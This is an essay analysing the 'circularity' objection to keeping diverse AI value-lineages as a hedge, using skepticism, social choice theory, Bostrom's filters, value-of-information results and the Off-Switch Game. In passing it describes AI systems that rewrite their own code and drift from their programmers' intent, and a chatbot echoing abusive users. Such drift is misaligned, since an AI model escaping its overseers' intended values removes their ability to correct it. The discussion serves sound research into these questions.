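# Who judges the judge? Circularity in keeping diverse AI values as a hedge

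## What a diversity hedge is and where a judge enters

A diversity hedge is a strategy for dealing with uncertainty about values. People keep several lines of AI systems with different values in existence, rather than building one set of values into every powerful system, so that a mistake about what matters does not spoil the whole future. Supporters often also hope that somebody will later be able to tell which line had the best values and will give it more influence.

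One objection to that hope is that the judge, whether a parliament, a panel of philosophers or another AI system, has values too, and those values will shape the verdict. If so, the people who set up the hedge made the choice of values when they chose the judge, rather than postponing it. This is the circularity argument. Nobody appears to have published it in full as an argument about AI, but its parts appear in moral philosophy, AI ethics and social choice theory, the study of how groups turn many preferences into one decision.

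### Lineages and moral uncertainty

An AI lineage is a line of AI systems in which each system descends from earlier ones, or learns from them in training, and takes on roughly the same values. Robin Hanson, an economist who worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993, took the family metaphor almost literally in his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). He argued that people are now giving AI systems tendencies to value things like laughter, friendship, law and liberty, and that those systems will tend to pass them on when they help build better ones. He concluded that future AIs are humanity's descendants and that it is a mistake to fear them as a rival species.

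Values may change as they pass down such a line. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) tells a story, labelled speculative, about AI systems that modify their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. In it, the systems least constrained by their original programmers improve fastest and drift furthest from what the programmers intended. So the words "roughly the same values" matter, because if a lineage drifts far enough, the people who kept it alive as one of several candidates no longer have the values they meant to keep.

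Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral view is right, as opposed to not knowing the facts. Someone may know exactly how the hens on a farm live and still not know how much their suffering should count against cheap eggs, and more facts about the farm may not help.

The difficulty grows as the cases get stranger. In *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, Hanson observed that most people's values have enough detail for the world they live in but very little for worlds unlike it. Someone who wants to extend those values must decide which of the influences behind them (genes, culture, accidents of biography) to keep and which to discard as random error. Hanson found no principled way to choose, and felt pushed towards the extreme answer that his core value is to keep winning at natural selection.

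A reader replied beneath the post that there may be nothing to find out, since without moral facts that hold independently of anyone's mind there is "only a choice to be made". This matters for the diversity hedge because waiting to learn which values are right makes sense only if there is something to learn. That could be a mind-independent moral fact, or it could be what people would value if they had more information and had reflected for longer, a standard philosophers discuss as idealization.

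Reflection can also go wrong, and guesses about how badly differ widely. In the comments on *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, one participant asked how much of the future's potential value people will lose by deliberating badly, for instance by falling for bad ideas and asking their AIs to lock them in. That participant guessed "easily >50%". Another guessed about 20 percent, half of it from errors that the wisest living humans could avoid. Neither offered data, but even the lower guess is high enough to make some form of insurance attractive.

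### The decentralist case

People who want many lineages tend to distrust whoever would pick just one, or to doubt that anyone could pick well. A passage in the Foresight Institute's *9. WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, a chapter on artificial intelligence, is mainly about the doubt. According to the passage, a single dominant AI with "high-value" goals would need an answer to disagreements about value that philosophers have never settled, and an answer that suited humans might still not suit their non-human descendants.

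In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected to central control even when its purpose is safety, because "the center is often itself the source of risk". Some of his evidence came from the Covid pandemic, including the years the World Health Organization took to acknowledge airborne spread. The title stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", and he favoured technologies that distribute power over those that hand it to "a singular elite that decides what is true, false, good or evil" for everybody else. He wanted tools that keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

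In the World Health Organization example, an authority got a fact wrong. The example applies to values only if authorities get those wrong too, which seems likely enough. Researchers could eventually show that the virus was airborne, but it is much less clear what would show that an authority had the wrong values.

Buterin's distrust also extends to the state, corporations and uncontrolled civil society. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies*, he wrote in a later essay that people value the progress each of these three centres of power brings and fear its excessive growth. That leaves few obvious candidates for judge.

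Some informal polling suggests that many people share the worry. Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2023) reported on nine Twitter polls by Buterin, which Clark called extremely unscientific. In all nine, most respondents would rather delay advanced AI by a decade than let a single group monopolize it, whether a corporation, a government or a multinational body. Clark also quoted Buterin's description of an alternative that many people find appealing, which is to make sure that there are "lots of people and companies developing lots of AIs", so that none becomes far more powerful than the rest. Buterin himself had doubts about this theory. Keeping Ethereum decentralized had taken constant deliberate effort, and he suspected that a balance among superintelligent AIs would be even less stable.

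Beren Millidge is more hopeful about the balance. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026) cites diminishing returns to intelligence, physical limits on hardware and narrow gaps between competitors as reasons to expect several powerful AIs rather than a single ruler. If one AI is going to dominate, its makers have to get its values exactly right at the first attempt, whereas a failure in one of several comparably powerful AIs need not be fatal.

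Hanson wants variety for a different reason. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he argued that norms and status markers are hard to vary among people who live together, so they improve mainly through selection among whole cultures. That requires cultures to differ and some of them to fail. He wrote that cultures now differ less than they did a few centuries ago, face weaker selection and change faster from within, so their values may be drifting away from what keeps a society going. He called this plausible though not obvious, and took falling fertility as one sign of it. Digital minds could restore strong selection, because people can make them so quickly that their wages would fall to subsistence, exposing them to poverty, disease and war. But if humans hold the values of digital minds fixed, the drift continues, which Hanson counts as a neglected drawback of AI safety efforts.

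So Buterin and Hanson both oppose central control of AI but want different things from diversity. Buterin wants it to protect everybody, whichever AI turns out badly. Hanson wants it as raw material for a process in which some cultures die out. If a lineage went extinct, a reader of Buterin might think the arrangement had failed, while a reader of Hanson would think it was working.

### Four lineages, one of them good

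A small example with invented numbers helps distinguish these purposes. Suppose there are four AI lineages, A, B, C and D, and exactly one has good values. People's present best guess is A, which has a 0.4 probability of being the good one, while B, C and D have a probability of 0.2 each. The future scores 1 if the good lineage guides all of it and 0 if it guides none. Handing everything to A today then has an expected score of 0.4.

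Diversity might serve simply to spread the risk. Give each lineage a quarter of the world's resources, permanently, and the good one is certain to have a quarter. Nobody ever has to find out which one it is. Whether this beats a bet on A depends on how the value of the future rises with the good lineage's share:

| How value depends on the good lineage's share | Everything to A | A quarter to each |
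|---|---|---|
| Value equals the share | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Value equals the square root of the share | 0.4 | 0.5 |

In the upper row, spreading the risk gives up more than a third of the expected value in exchange for certainty. In the lower row, spreading has the higher expected value because the good lineage does most of its good with its first resources. (Giving four sevenths to A and one seventh to each of the others does slightly better still, at about 0.53.) Both rows ignore the possibility that the lineages without good values, which would hold three quarters of the world, might do active harm or attack the good one. Buterin's defensive technologies would help here, since a permanent quarter is worth having only if the good lineage can keep it.

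Diversity can also produce evidence. If large numbers of people live alongside A for fifty years, and others alongside B, they will learn things that nobody could have worked out in advance, such as how long people lived, what they complained about, and which communities they left when they were free to leave. But people need some view of what matters to count these facts for or against a lineage. One reader of the record will admire a long, placid life in which nobody argues, and another will find it horrifying. Evidence also makes no difference unless the lineages' shares change in response to it. If the four lineages keep their quarters regardless of what people learn, the upper row of the table still gives 0.25.

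A diversity hedge can also keep the candidates available, which is the use that most interests people who hope to recognize the best values later. A seed bank works this way. It preserves old varieties of wheat in case a new disease makes one of them valuable, but the seeds add nothing to the harvest until a breeder picks some out and somebody plants them. The benefit of keeping a choice open until people know more is called option value, and in the example of the four lineages it could be large. If all four survive and the good one eventually receives everything, the score is 1, which is more than any fixed division can offer.

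But something has to move the resources. As long as the shares don't change, the good lineage keeps only a quarter of them. Moving them blindly, such as by lottery, gives an expected score of 0.25 again, which is worse than backing A today. Keeping four lineages alive makes a score of 1 possible, but whether anyone gets it depends on what chooses among them.

### Selectors and judges

A selector is any person, rule or process that determines which lineages gain or lose influence. A judge is a selector that evaluates the lineages against some standard and acts on the result. A constitutional court, a referendum, or an AI system tasked with ranking A, B, C and D could be a judge.

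Some arrangements look like judges but are not selectors. Buterin wrote in *d/acc* that he would support a way to pause AI worldwide if he became convinced that liability rules were too weak. In one version, a chip in industrial AI hardware would stop it from running without new signatures each week from three major international bodies. Those bodies would evaluate how dangerous the situation was, but they could only authorize all of the hardware or none of it. They could not deliberately favour B over C, though a pause might happen to hurt one more than the other.

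Competition is the reverse case, because it selects without a judge. In Hendrycks's story, companies with less capable AI designs copy more capable ones, and some designs spread while others perish. Every company evaluates something, usually an AI's effectiveness and cost, but nobody compares the values of the competing designs and decides which should prevail. This can lead to what Guive Assadi of the Center for the Governance of AI calls an evolutionary future. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines this as a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, and gives the rise of agriculture as a past change of this kind.

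Competition need not reduce the field to a single winner. Millidge noted in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) that plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no one "uber-plankton" has replaced all the others. This gives some reason to expect variety to survive among AIs, but less reason to expect a variety of values, and Millidge conceded that plankton can hardly be said to have any.

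A second reader of *Which Of Your Origins Are You?* put a case to Hanson that casts doubt on whether competition escapes the objection about judges. In one future, Hanson's descendants have turned into mouse-like rodents without higher intelligence, and aliens who like them have carried them all over the galaxy. In another, his descendants are intelligent people, far fewer in number, whom the aliens confine to Earth. The rodents do far better at natural selection, but the reader expected Hanson to prefer the people. Anyone who does is acting as a judge, because they are comparing the two outcomes by their own standard instead of leaving the matter to competition.

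Suppose people keep lineages A, B, C and D alive and leave the choice among them to a later judge. At most, a critic could conclude from the circularity argument that the hedge collapses, because picking the judge amounts to picking a lineage. The hedge would then be worth no more than choosing a lineage now, which is 0.4 in the example. To resist that conclusion, a defender has to show that people can choose a judge who is more likely than they are to find the good lineage, without already knowing which one it is. It would also help if some judges were more neutral than others, for instance by giving none of the four lineages an initial advantage. The question is whether either of these is possible, or whether a diversity hedge is only a bet on the judge.

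## The circularity argument, premise by premise

Assembled from its scattered sources, the circularity argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A diversity hedge pays only if somebody later recognizes the best lineage and gives it more influence.
2. Nobody can recognize the best lineage without a standard for comparing lineages.
3. Every such standard favours some values over others.
4. Somebody has to fix the standard, either before the selection starts or while it is going on.
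5. So whoever fixes the standard makes the real choice of values.

Premise 1 is too broad, because permanent quarter shares can beat a bet on A even if nobody recognizes which lineage is good. But the premise does hold for the more ambitious hope that the good lineage eventually receives everything.

Premise 2 is true almost by the definition of a judge. The standard doesn't have to be written down. A panel that judges entirely by feeling still has one, because its members feel that some lineages are better than others.

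Premise 3 is easy to misread. To be useful, a standard must end up favouring some lineage, but it need not have favoured that lineage from the start. The organizers of a ten-mile race, for example, favour stamina over sprinting when they choose the distance, but they may have no idea who will win.

Founders can't avoid a choice by leaving the standard open and letting it emerge along the way, because they would still choose the people or procedure that determines it. The last words of premise 4 cover this case.

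That leaves the conclusion, and the trouble with it is the phrase "the real choice of values", which could mean at least three things.

### Influence, determination and collapse

The weakest reading is that the judge's values influence the result, meaning that a judge with other values would sometimes have picked a different lineage on the same evidence. A stronger reading is that the judge's values determine the result, so once the founders appoint the judge, the same lineage wins whatever the evidence turns out to be. The strongest reading, collapse, is that the hedge is worth no more than the 0.4 the founders can get by backing A today.

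Suppose the founders can appoint one of three judges to review the record after people have lived alongside the lineages for fifty years. The entries show which lineage each judge would pick.

| What the record shows | Judge who counts length of life | Judge who counts how rarely people leave | Judge loyal to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| People live longest with A and leave B least | A | B | A |
| People live longest with C and leave D least | C | D | A |
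| People live longest with C and also leave C least | C | C | A |

All three judges have values, and those values make a difference in every row, because at least two judges always disagree about the same evidence. A critic needs only premises 2, 3 and 4 to establish this: judging requires a standard, different standards favour different values, and somebody sets the standard.

To show that the choice of judge determines the verdict, the argument needs a further premise, that the evidence makes no difference to the verdict. This is true of only one of the three judges, the one loyal to A. Founders who appoint the judge who counts length of life have not chosen between A and C, and cannot yet tell which will win.

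A critic can reply that these founders have still chosen a value, namely long life. They have, and this will matter a great deal if long life is the wrong thing to count. But the reply replaces the question of whether the founders have already picked a lineage with the question of whether they are more likely to be right about a broad standard than about a whole lineage. They might well be, since many people who could not say which of two governments is better can say that famine counts against a government.

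To show that the hedge collapses, the argument needs the restricted form of premise 1 and the claim that the founders cannot appoint a judge who is more likely than they are to find the good lineage. If the judge is loyal to A, the hedge collapses, because appointing that judge is just a slow way of backing A. If the judge counts length of life, the result depends on how often the lineage whose people live longest is also the good one. If that happens more than four times in ten, and waiting has no downside, the hedge is worth more than choosing now. The judge's values influence the result in both cases, so that influence alone doesn't make the hedge collapse.

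Leaving the choice to a judge can have value even if her verdict is already determined. Suppose a judge made up her mind about the four lineages years ago, won't tell anybody what she thinks, and won't change her verdict whatever the evidence. If she is right about such matters seven times in ten, leaving the choice to her is still worth 0.7. The founders would want some reason to believe she is right that often, though, and philosophers have long doubted that anyone can supply one.

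### Regress, circle or bare assumption

Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, describes five "modes", or patterns of argument, that lead people to suspend judgement. He probably lived in the second or third century CE (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Sextus Empiricus*, 2014), and he credited the modes only to "the later Sceptics". Sienkiewicz's *Five Modes of Scepticism* (2013) calls them Agrippan, after the sceptic Agrippa.

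According to two of the modes, a dispute needs settling because people disagree and because how a thing appears depends on who is looking at it. The other three block the ways of settling it. If someone claims that the dispute can be decided, the sceptics "ask by what is it to be decided", and then ask for a proof of the answer. That proof may need another proof, and so on without end; it may rely on what it was supposed to establish; or it may stop at something the speaker assumes.

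Suppose the founders of a hedge appoint a panel of philosophers, and a supporter of lineage D asks why she should trust the panel. If the founders reply that another panel vetted this one, she will ask who vetted the other panel. If they say that the panel has good judgement because it admires lineage A, but their reason for thinking well of A is that the panel admires it, their argument is circular. And if they assert without argument that philosophers are good at judging AI values, she can deny it without argument too.

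Sextus Empiricus raised three further objections to bare assumptions. He argued that an opponent has as much right to assume the opposite, that assuming something true instead of proving it makes it suspect, and that if assuming is acceptable at all, people might as well assume the disputed conclusion directly. The third objection is nearly the same as the argument for collapse, since founders who can assume that the panel is right could just as easily assume that A is the best lineage.

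But the assumption that a long life is better than a short one, other things being equal, is much smaller than the assumption that A is the best of the four lineages. Supporters of all four might grant the smaller assumption, and together with fifty years of records it could still help to decide between them.

The sceptics' remedy is also of limited use to people who have to act. The founders can suspend belief about which lineage is best, but leaving each lineage with a quarter of the world is still a decision. Sextus Empiricus saw this difficulty and distinguished a criterion for belief from a criterion for action. He wrote that sceptics cannot be wholly inactive, so they follow nature, bodily needs, the skills they have learned, and local laws and customs. Custom, for instance, leads them to treat piety as good. A sceptic could run a diversity hedge on these terms without claiming to have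 proved anything, but the hedge would then favour the customs of the place its founders came from.

Montaigne described this problem in the late sixteenth century. He wrote that people need an instrument to judge appearances, a demonstration to check the instrument, and an instrument to check the demonstration, which puts them on a wheel. Founders are on the same wheel if they test judges by whether the judges pick good lineages, while relying on those judges to tell them which lineages are good.

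### Starting from cases or from a rule

In *The Problem of the Criterion*, Roderick Chisholm (1982) illustrated Montaigne's wheel with a pile of apples, an example he borrowed from Descartes. Anybody can sort good apples from bad, because people already know how good apples look and taste. Sorting good beliefs from bad is harder, because people need a good method to do it, and to tell whether a method is good they need to see whether it picks out good beliefs.

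Chisholm put the problem as two questions: what do we know, and how do we decide whether we know it? A sceptic thinks that answering either question requires first answering the other, so nobody can answer either. Those Chisholm called methodists start with a rule and accept whatever it implies about particular cases. Particularists start with cases they are sure of and look for rules that fit them. Chisholm was a particularist, as was G. E. Moore, who would hold up his hand and say that if a theory implied he could not know it was a hand, the theory should be rejected.

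The problem also has a moral version. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* attributes it to Michael DePaul, who asked which of our actions are right and what the criteria of right action are. For a diversity hedge, the questions become which lineages are good and how anyone can tell.

Methodist founders might decide that the best lineage is the one people leave least often, and promise to abide by the result. Chisholm objected that rules of this kind are sweeping and arbitrary, and that they can reject good beliefs along with bad ones. He thought Hume's rule, which traced all knowledge of facts to sensation, had left Hume unable to know that there were trees or houses. Similarly, if D brings up its people so that they cannot imagine living anywhere else, hardly anyone will leave, and D will win without a strict methodist having any grounds to object.

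Particularist founders would object. They might start from the conviction that a lineage that tortures people for amusement is bad, and reject any judge who ranked such a lineage highly. They would then leave harder comparisons to the remaining judges. But Chisholm's imagined sceptic would ask why they need a method if they can already see which lineages are good. On this view, founders who know enough to test the judge also know enough to choose the lineage themselves.

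That does not follow. People can check a thermometer in melting ice and boiling water, then use it to measure a bath of unknown temperature. Similarly, a judge who gets the easy cases right earns some trust on the difficult ones. How much trust depends on how closely the difficult cases resemble the easy ones, and here the founders are worse off than the thermometer's owner. Some of the lineages may build worlds on which, as Hanson observed, most people's values give very little guidance. The founders may also disagree about which cases are easy. Chisholm could rely on the senses, which he trusted unless he had reason to doubt them, and most people's senses largely agree, but moral convictions vary more. Particularism therefore looks better suited to ruling out appalling judges than to finding one who can choose between A and B when both seem decent.

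Another school, the coherentists, would have the founders adjust their rules and their verdicts on cases to each other until they all fit together. This is probably closest to what sensible people would do over fifty years. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it still begs the question against a sceptic, because the coherentist assumes that people have some answers to start from. Two groups that start from different convictions may also settle on different rules and verdicts.

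Chisholm admitted that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question", and he thought that sceptics beg it too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they assume that neither question has an answer independent of the other, and that this prevents people from answering either. Robert Amico objected that begging the question left Chisholm with no good reason to prefer particularism. Chisholm replied that particularists can at least give a reasonable account of knowledge, though he agreed that the problem has no solution.

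The problem of the criterion applies to choosing a lineage now as well as to keeping several and judging them later. If nobody can justify a standard for judging lineages, then the founders cannot justify their present belief that A has a 0.4 chance of being the good one. A critic who uses the problem against the later judge has to explain why it is less serious for the people who would choose now.

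### Who counts, how to measure and how to combine

The argument takes a more practical form in AI ethics. Some researchers have hoped to avoid choosing an AI's values by having the AI take them from society. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", for example, would have an AI work out what humanity would want if people were wiser and "had grown up farther together". Others proposed a "bottom-up" ethics, in which an AI would learn ethics from those around it, as children do.

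Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, replied that society has no single view for an AI to find, because the result depends on how the designers combine people's views. The designers have to make three decisions first, and anybody who would let the public choose among lineages A to D has to make the same three.

Standing is the question of whose views count. About a quarter of living people are under fifteen, and future generations could vastly outnumber everyone alive. Seth Baum also considered the standing of animals and AI systems. An AI can copy itself, so if every copy has a vote, AIs could easily outvote everyone else, and a referendum on the lineages would be won by whichever lineage copied itself fastest. But if no copy has a vote, the designers may be denying one to beings who deserve it.

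The measurement question is how to find out the views of those who count. Seth Baum described an environmentalist who drives fast. An AI would conclude that she wanted speed if it watched her, but that she wanted to save energy if it asked her. He also cited a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present. Their estimates of the discount rate ran from minus 6 percent, which makes later gains worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes later gains worth nothing. Much of the spread seemed to come from differences in method. A judge who wanted to know whether people preferred a thrifty lineage or a lavish one could get either answer by choosing the right study.

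Aggregation is the question of how to combine the views. Seth Baum used an old puzzle of Condorcet's, in which three voters rank three options in these orders:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | B | C |
| Y | B | C | A |
| Z | C | A | B |

Three voters can rank three lineages so that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. If they vote on two lineages first and then put the winner against the third, the order determines the result. C wins if the first vote is A against B, A wins if it is B against C, and B wins if it is A against C. An official who knows the three rankings can therefore choose the lineage by choosing the order of the votes, and the circularity argument is entirely right about that official. An official who doesn't know the rankings affects the result just as much, but can't predict how.

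Seth Baum argued that designers cannot hand these decisions over to the process, because the process has to start with some answer to them. In his example, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote because men voted to give it to them, so the original decision about who had standing determined who made the later one.

The example is a good one, but it is better evidence that the choice of who decides influences the outcome than that it determines the outcome. Men's values certainly mattered, since men could have kept refusing to let women vote. Yet an all-male electorate eventually led to one that included women. Whoever first restricted the vote to men chose who would decide the question without settling what they would decide.

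Seth Baum also challenged the idea that a large crowd chooses more wisely than a few designers, since "more wisely" depends on a standard. If the standard is the crowd's own view, the claim is circular, because it says only that crowds approve of their own choices. If the standard comes from somewhere else, somebody has already picked an ethical view. This objection defeats the argument that a crowd's approval proves its wisdom, but it does not show that crowds are unreliable. If some lineage is best, a crowd might be quite good at finding it, even though nobody could prove this without assuming something about what "best" means. Baum left open whether crowds tend to get better results by a given standard.

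Baum and Slavkovik (2025) built on these three decisions in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. They disagreed with Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, who had argued that social choice should guide how AI developers deal with diverse human feedback. Baum and Slavkovik argued that developers who combine people's opinions instead of weighing moral considerations themselves still make moral choices, but move them elsewhere, often where outsiders find them harder to see.

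One of their examples shows that the rule for combining considerations can change which options are acceptable, even when the facts and the ratings on each consideration stay the same. A moderation system has to decide whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child in wartime. Leaving it up does well on public access and historical importance but badly on protecting children. Removing it does well on protecting children, makes no difference to access and does badly on historical importance. If an option is acceptable only when it does well on at least two counts, the system must leave the post up. If doing badly on any count rules an option out, neither option may be acceptable.

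Kevin Baum and Slavkovik wanted developers to state their assumptions, expose them to criticism and stay willing to revise them, rather than give up on combining people's views. That is sensible, and moving the choice from which option wins to how to decide can be worthwhile in itself. The supporters of A and D will never agree that A should win, but they might agree that adults should have one vote each.

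### Bostrom's filters

The published proposal that comes closest to relying on many AIs with different values is in Bostrom (2014), *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*. If people had to build a superintelligent AI before they knew how to give it good values, they could try to make it follow the lead of other superintelligences that might exist elsewhere in the universe or beyond. In one version, the AI would work out what program those alien AIs would tell it to run if somebody asked them. Bostrom regarded the approach as a second-best and named it after the Hail Mary, a desperate long pass in American football.

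The hope is that some of the aliens care at least a little about beings like us. Bostrom thought the odds would improve if the AI combined the advice of many aliens, or if it listened only to those more likely than average to be friendly to humans. The second option requires what he called a filter, a workable test for choosing which alien AIs to listen to, and this reintroduces a judge.

He would have preferred to filter for "an AI with human-friendly values", but that looked very hard to program, and the difficulty of programming human values was the reason for asking the aliens. So he looked for simpler tests that might go along with friendliness. Programmers could prefer AIs that began as something like a copy of a brain to AIs that evolved through trial and error, if they had reason to think the former were kinder, which he did not claim. They could look for signs of competence or benevolence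 in the civilization that built the AI. They could also admit only AIs that arose independently, so that none could gain influence by copying itself, which is the problem Seth Baum found with giving AIs votes.

All of these filters favour some values, and human programmers would have to choose them. But the programmers would need only a feature that they could recognize and that went along with friendliness more often than chance. They would not need to know in advance which aliens were friendly, or to write down everything that friendliness involves. Whether a feature goes along with friendliness is partly a question of fact, and people can be right about it without having solved ethics. It is hard to see how anybody could gather evidence about aliens, but founders who live alongside four lineages for fifty years would have a better chance.

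Bostrom also suggested giving a single AI a mixture of values, which would work rather like giving each lineage a permanent quarter share. He argued that if human values need only modest resources to do very well, making sure they get some weight may matter more than trying to get all of it. With a mixture, nobody has to pick a winner later, so it seems to avoid premise 1. But he would have left out values that might be "outright evil or anti-humane", and somebody has to decide which values those are. The founders of the four-lineage hedge also chose A, B, C and D as the candidates before any judge was involved.

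### Unavoidable choices can still differ

Every arrangement reflects somebody's values, but it doesn't follow that every arrangement is equally partisan or that the founders may as well pick their favourite lineage. Take electoral districts, which Seth Baum used to show how grouping voters can change a result. Somebody has to draw the boundaries, and any boundaries will help some candidates. A commission that tries to keep towns together and never looks at how anybody votes still has values, and its map may help one party by accident. But it leaves the voters much more of the decision than a party that draws the boundaries street by street to protect its own seats.

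Seth Baum allowed that combining society's views can "at most" reduce how far designers impose their own. He meant this as a limit, but it implies that designers can impose their views to a greater or lesser degree. He made a similar comparison when he discussed Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was soon repeating the obscenities of a persistent minority. He wrote that a rule of one vote per person would have given everyone an equal say and might have produced better results.

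Someone who thinks animals should have a say would also call one vote per person partisan, and she would have a point, since it gives animals no vote. But she could still distinguish that rule from one under which A wins whatever anyone thinks.

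## When leaving the choice to a later judge beats choosing now

The founders of a diversity hedge have to trust somebody's standard, but they may not have to trust it very much. Suppose they can either give everything to lineage A today, with a 0.4 probability of success, or keep all four lineages and appoint a judge who will give everything to one of them in fifty years.

A judge is sound if her standard makes her likely to recognize the good lineage. A sound judge picks it with probability 0.8, because even she can misread the evidence. An unsound judge picks it with probability 0.1, which is worse than the 0.25 of a lottery because her standard can steer her away from it. If she prizes obedience, for instance, she may reject the good lineage because its people argue.

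If r is the probability that the founders appoint a sound judge, the hedge is worth

0.8r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.1 + 0.7r.

This is more than 0.4 whenever r is greater than 3/7, or about 0.43. Waiting may also have drawbacks, such as the effort of guarding the lineages from one another, or the misery of people who spend fifty years under a bad one. If these lower the value of waiting by 0.05, r has to exceed 0.5. So the founders need only slightly better than even odds on their judge, rather than near certainty.

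The answer changes quickly if they are more confident in A:

| Probability that A is good | r needed if waiting is free | r needed if waiting costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Once the founders are 80 percent sure of A, no judge in this model can improve on choosing now. A hedge therefore suits people who are unsure, but people who are confident but mistaken will see no point in it.

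### When the hedge collapses exactly

The circularity argument is strongest when every judge picks the lineage that shares her values. A judge with good values then picks the good lineage with probability 1 instead of 0.8, and a judge with bad values picks it with probability 0 instead of 0.1, so the hedge is worth exactly r.

Suppose also that a sound judge is no easier to identify than a good lineage, so that r is 0.4. Then the hedge is worth 0.4, the same as backing A today. The two values would also match if the founders were 30 percent or 70 percent sure of both A and their judge.

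The result depends on both assumptions. If judges always support their own side but the founders can find a sound judge six times in ten, the hedge is worth 0.6. If the founders are no better at finding judges than at finding lineages, but judges do respond to evidence, the hedge could be better or worse than choosing now. With the original 0.8 and 0.1, it is worth 0.38, slightly less than choosing now, because sound judges make mistakes and unsound ones rarely choose well. If unsound judges did as well as a lottery, it would be worth 0.47. That could happen if the judge who counts length of life were wrong about what matters most, but good lineages also tended to keep people alive.

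A judge is most likely to support her own side when one of the lineages produced her. An AI system descended from lineage A, or a person A has educated since birth, may share A's values so completely that fifty years of records make no difference to the verdict. The records could also make no difference if the lineages agree about every fact and differ only about ultimate ends. They are more likely to matter if several lineages could meet the judge's standard, because she then has to check the record to find out which one does.

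Whether sound judges are as hard to find as good lineages depends on how the founders can test them. If the only test is whether a judge ranks A to D correctly, the founders must already know the correct ranking to apply it. This is Montaigne's wheel again, and they have no reason to expect r to be above 0.4. If they can test judges on easier cases, they may do better. They may also have more good candidates to choose from, because a dozen judges with different standards might all pick the one good lineage of the four, though there may be many more ways to be a bad judge too.

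### Information that costs nothing

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that people who maximize expected utility should never expect to lose by gathering free information before they choose. This well-known theorem seems to favour waiting, whatever the founders think of the lineages. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traced Good's idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

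The proof is short, and Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reduced it to the order of two operations. Someone who chooses now has to pick one act and live with it whatever the evidence would have shown. Someone who chooses later can pick the best act for each possible result. She can always pick the same act every time, so she cannot expect to do worse. In symbols, if g(k, j) is the utility of act j when the result is k, multiplied by the probability of that result, then

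Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j).

The right-hand side is the value of choosing now. The left-hand side is larger if at least one possible result would improve the decision.

In the example of the four lineages, suppose the record points to one lineage and is right half the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other three. The founders should follow it, which raises their chance of success from 0.4 to 0.5. If the record is right only 30 percent of the time, A is still the better choice even when the record points to B, so the founders should ignore it and keep their 0.4 chance. Poor evidence doesn't lower their chance of success because they don't have to act on it.

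Skyrms pointed out that the theorem assumes the person who gathers the information is certain that she will update her beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. His counterexamples were a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, and a "compulsive loser" who learns the right lesson and then picks the worst option. Few people have to worry about this when they decide for themselves, but the founders of a hedge are leaving the decision to somebody else fifty years later, and they can hardly be certain that this person will update correctly or choose well.

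Gathering the information must also leave the options unchanged. Skyrms illustrated this with a film in which Abbott gives Costello a match to keep dry. When they need it, Costello is sure it is dry because he lit it earlier to check. The four lineages could also change while the information is being gathered. They might change one another, or drift so far in fifty years that the lineage with a good record no longer exists in the form that earned it.

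The theorem has other limits even when the chooser stays the same person. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it does not hold in general on plausible theories of how to decide with imprecise beliefs or desires. This is a problem for founders, who would struggle to defend an exact probability of 0.4 over a range from 0.2 to 0.6.

### Deferring is not the same as learning

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a closely related choice. A robot is considering an action and can let a human switch it off. The robot's goal is to benefit the human, but it does not know whether the action would benefit or harm her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her answer.

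If the human approves the action exactly when it benefits her, the robot never expects to do worse by waiting for her decision, and it expects to do better if it thinks the action could either help or harm her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared this reasoning to the theorem that free information never lowers expected value.

In an example from Stuart Russell, a robot called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. He thinks its value to her could be anywhere from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If he asks first, there is a 60 percent chance she will say yes, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

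This looks like an argument for the hedge if the founders stand in for Rob, the judge for Alice, and the plan to hand everything to A for the hotel. But the result depends on Alice being good at choosing what benefits her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

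For beliefs that follow a normal distribution, they worked out how much the robot gains or loses by deferring instead of taking its own best option:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of the benefit and σ² measures its uncertainty. E[π′] measures how sharply the human's approval rises as the benefit rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is better than choosing now when the robot is very uncertain and the human's choices follow the benefit closely. It does worse when the robot has a strong opinion and the human often overrules it for no good reason. The table of values for r has the same pattern, since founders who are more confident in A need a better judge.

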